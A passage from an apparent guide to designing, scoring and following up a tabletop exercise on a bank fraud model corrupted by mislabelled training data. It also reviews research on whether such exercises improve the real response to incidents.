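**Inject 4, minute 90: missing logs (Tuesday, 14:00).** The players see how the four stored models perform on 100 confirmed frauds from the segment. The three newest catch 41, 38 and 40 of them, and the archived one catches 80. The access logs go back 30 days, but the oldest faulty model went live 40 days ago. The facilitator asks, "Which version can you go back to, and how do you know it's clean?"

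The players should rule out the three newest models and check the archived model's snapshot against the case system. They should stop log deletion, ask the supplier for its own logs, and record that the bank may never learn who used the account before day −30. Likely errors are proposing "the previous version" without asking which version that is, and concluding from 30 days of ordinary log entries that nothing happened earlier.

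**Inject 5, minute 110: another bank (Tuesday, 16:00).** The lawyer receives a message from a bank that uses the same labelling tool and has also found frauds relabelled as "genuine". The facilitator asks whether the incident is reportable, when the reporting period began and what to tell the other bank.

Suppose the players date their awareness of the incident from the discovery of the altered labels at 10:00 on Tuesday. Under the EU rules, the first notification is then due by 10:00 on Wednesday at the latest, or by 20:30 on Tuesday if they classify the incident as major at 16:30 that day. A lawyer could argue that the bank became aware on Monday, so the players should record their reasoning as well as the time. They can give the other bank the tool's version and the date of the earliest known false label.

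The first notification doesn't have to state the cause, but players may want to delay notifying until they know it. They may also treat the second bank's message as proof of an attack, even though a faulty release would affect both banks in the same way.

**Inject 6, minute 130: a clean model (Thursday, 9:00).** The archived model has passed its checks. Its recall for the whole bank is 75%, compared with 78% for the corrupted model and 80% normally. A model trained on corrected labels needs another week of testing. The facilitator asks where the bank should use the archived model and who makes that decision.

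The executive should make the decision in her own name, use the archived model only in the damaged segment, and set an end date. At €500 per missed fraud, this saves €20,000 every two weeks, while using the archived model everywhere would cost an extra €30,000. Players who look only at overall recall will keep the corrupted model because its recall is 78%, compared with 75% for the archived model. Those who care only that the archived model is clean will use it everywhere. A group that agrees on the right answer may still forget to record who decided.

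### Two endings

Two findings point to an attack. The supplier's logs show that someone used a stolen password on day −56 to alter the release before the two banks installed it. Most of the 60 payments also went to nine accounts, all opened in the same month.

**A faulty release.** The supplier had added a new verdict code, "fraud confirmed by telephone", which the program that copies verdicts didn't recognise and stored as "genuine". Only the team that handles the damaged segment had started using the new code. The payments went to unrelated recipients, and the supplier has reproduced the fault on a test system.

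The second ending isn't data poisoning, because nobody meant to corrupt the model. But the facilitator should point out that the good answers to all six injects are the same in both endings. The differences come afterwards. After the attack, the bank has to replace passwords and look for other changes the intruder made, whereas after the faulty release it can find every false label by searching for the new code. In either case, the bank may have to report the incident, and it owes the affected customers the same refunds.

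If the players have already told the supervisor or the other bank that the incident was an attack, the second ending shows them that their bank would have to withdraw an accusation it never needed to make. The two endings also make the exercise reusable, although returning players will recognise the injects.

### Scoring the decisions

The planners need to set the measures beforehand so that the data collector knows what to record. The example bank could use this sheet:

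| Measure | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the players halt retraining and pending launches? | Within 20 minutes of inject 1 | Before inject 3 | Later or never |
| Did one named person decide on rollback? | Yes, with an end date | The group agreed and added a name later | Nobody could say who decided |
| Did they save the evidence first? | Yes, all of it | They copied some of it first | They changed the account, labels or model first |
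| Did they record the notification decision? | Yes, with the time and reasons | They left out the time or the reasons | No |
| Did they keep more than one cause open? | Yes, until the ending | They settled on one but recorded their doubts | They reported a guess as fact |

The time in the first row shows how much evidence the players needed before they acted. Because a tabletop exercise compresses days into hours, 20 minutes in the room doesn't show how quickly the bank would act on an ordinary working day. A team that halts retraining only after seeing the 60 altered labels would probably let the next update go ahead in a real incident if those labels took longer to find.

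The bank shouldn't rely on the total score, because a team can get eight points out of ten without halting retraining. In a real incident, that team would then train another corrupted model. A satisfaction survey would be even less informative. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) concludes that planners should match the evaluation to the purpose of the exercise. The data collector therefore has to record the team's decisions if the exercise is meant to test them.

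### Turning findings into changes

In the debrief, the facilitator asks the players what they did well, where they need training and which parts of the playbook should change. The evaluators then compare what happened with what the playbook requires, and look for the underlying cause of each difference. FEMA recommends a further meeting to agree on corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. If the example bank holds the exercise on 10 November 2026, its list might look like this:

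| Finding | Underlying cause | Change | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The players halted training but left a new model waiting to launch | The playbook doesn't say who stops a pending launch | Name that person in the halt step | Head of fraud operations | 24 November |
| Nobody could trace the service account before day −30 | One retention period covers all systems | Keep labelling and training logs for a year | Head of security | 15 December |
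| The executive asked for "the previous model" | The model list doesn't show which versions share training data | Add the snapshot and its checks to each entry | Head of model risk | 15 December |
| The players assumed that restoring a model takes an hour | Nobody has tried it | Hold a technical drill | Head of data engineering | 29 January |

The National AI Centre suggests ending its one-hour sessions with one to three actions that the organisation can make progress on within a few months. A longer list is more likely to go unfinished. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) point out that health services' exercises and real incidents keep producing the same lessons, which suggests that many organisations don't act on them.

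They also distinguish between correcting one process and questioning the assumptions behind it. Keeping labelling logs for a year would correct the process. The bank should also ask why it chose 30 days, since it may have made the same choice for other systems whose faults take months to appear.

### Do exercises improve the real response?

Skryabina and colleagues studied the response to the bombing of the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, local health services had held a tabletop exercise called Elsa and, a week later, a live exercise called Socrates. Both involved a new plan for distributing casualties between hospitals, which the services then used on the night of the attack.

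The researchers surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in the UK that year, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own training higher than the 50 who had not, with an average of 3.61 compared with 3.06. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), even allowing for the 18 comparisons in the same table.

But the two groups rated their own performance similarly (4.06 and 3.94), and about nine in ten in each group said their role had been clear. Experience and help from colleagues could explain this. In interviews, people who had attended the exercises said that colleagues who had missed them also benefited from working alongside those who had taken part. This would raise the performance of both groups and hide some of the exercises' benefit.

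Respondents credited the live exercise much more often than the tabletop. Of the 28 who had attended Socrates, the live exercise, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who had attended Elsa, the tabletop. Excluding the eight people who had attended both, 19 of 20 credited the live exercise and 2 of 5 credited the tabletop. These numbers are very small, and the comparison isn't quite fair, because Elsa was mainly for commanders while most respondents had hands-on roles.

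Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. People in the survey rated themselves, and staff who attend exercises may differ from those who don't. The 21 interviews are more persuasive on how exercises can help. Participants described specific problems, such as problems with blood supplies, that they had found in the exercise and dealt with before the attack. One interviewee doubted whether the training would have worked as well six months later.

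Other research rarely follows participants into a real emergency. Prashanth and colleagues found 13 studies of tabletop exercises for ambulance and other emergency medical services. Ten measured participants' reactions, ten measured learning and eight measured performance during the exercise. Only two looked at later behaviour and only three at results for the organisation, and the Manchester study is in both groups. The only randomised trial involved 83 paramedic students and tested what they remembered a week later.

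The same limits apply to other studies in health care. *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* reports that nurses knew more after a tabletop programme than before it. For *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007) ran 31 exercises with US health departments and drew their lessons from evaluation forms, after-action reports and participants' self-assessments.

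None of these studies involved a bank, and Prashanth and colleagues excluded cybersecurity exercises unless they had a medical component. A tabletop exercise plausibly helps a bank find gaps in its playbook and helps staff learn who makes each decision, since health workers report both benefits. Whether it reduces fraud losses in a real incident is unknown. After each incident, the bank can at least check whether the changes it made following an exercise had any effect.

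### When to hold a technical drill

The strongest objection to a tabletop exercise about a fraud model is that talking about a rollback can't show whether it works. Grance and colleagues likewise describe a tabletop exercise as discussion only, and say that checking that a system works requires a test with measurable criteria, in conditions as close as possible to normal operation. FEMA calls a practical check of a single function a drill.

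A drill should follow whenever a decision in the exercise depended on a technical claim that nobody has demonstrated. The data collector can note these claims as players make them, such as "we can restore that model in an hour" or "the halt also stops pending launches".

To test the first claim, the example bank asks an engineer who didn't build the archived model to restore it on a test system, using only the playbook. The bank could set these standards in advance:

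- The engineer finishes within two hours.
- The restored model gives every payment in the trusted set the same score as when the bank approved it.
- It responds within the payment system's time limit.
- The rule that sends payments to the archived model selects all payments in the damaged segment and no others, or about 160 a day.

Suppose the bank has renamed one of the model's input fields since it archived the model. The payment system finds no field with the old name and fills in zeros. The model runs without an error, but it catches 300 of the 500 frauds in the trusted set instead of 375. In the tabletop exercise, the players would have chosen this model and received full marks.

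After the archived model passes on the test system, the bank can let it score live payments for a day without acting on the scores. This comes close to real conditions at no risk to customers, but it doesn't test the switch between models. To test that, the bank can send payments from a few of its own accounts through the archived model and then switch back.

Grance and colleagues generally put discussion exercises before practical ones, so that people know their roles first. A bank that has never restored an old model might do better to start with the practical exercise. It could then write the measured restoration time into inject 6, so that the executive would have to account for a realistic delay when deciding.
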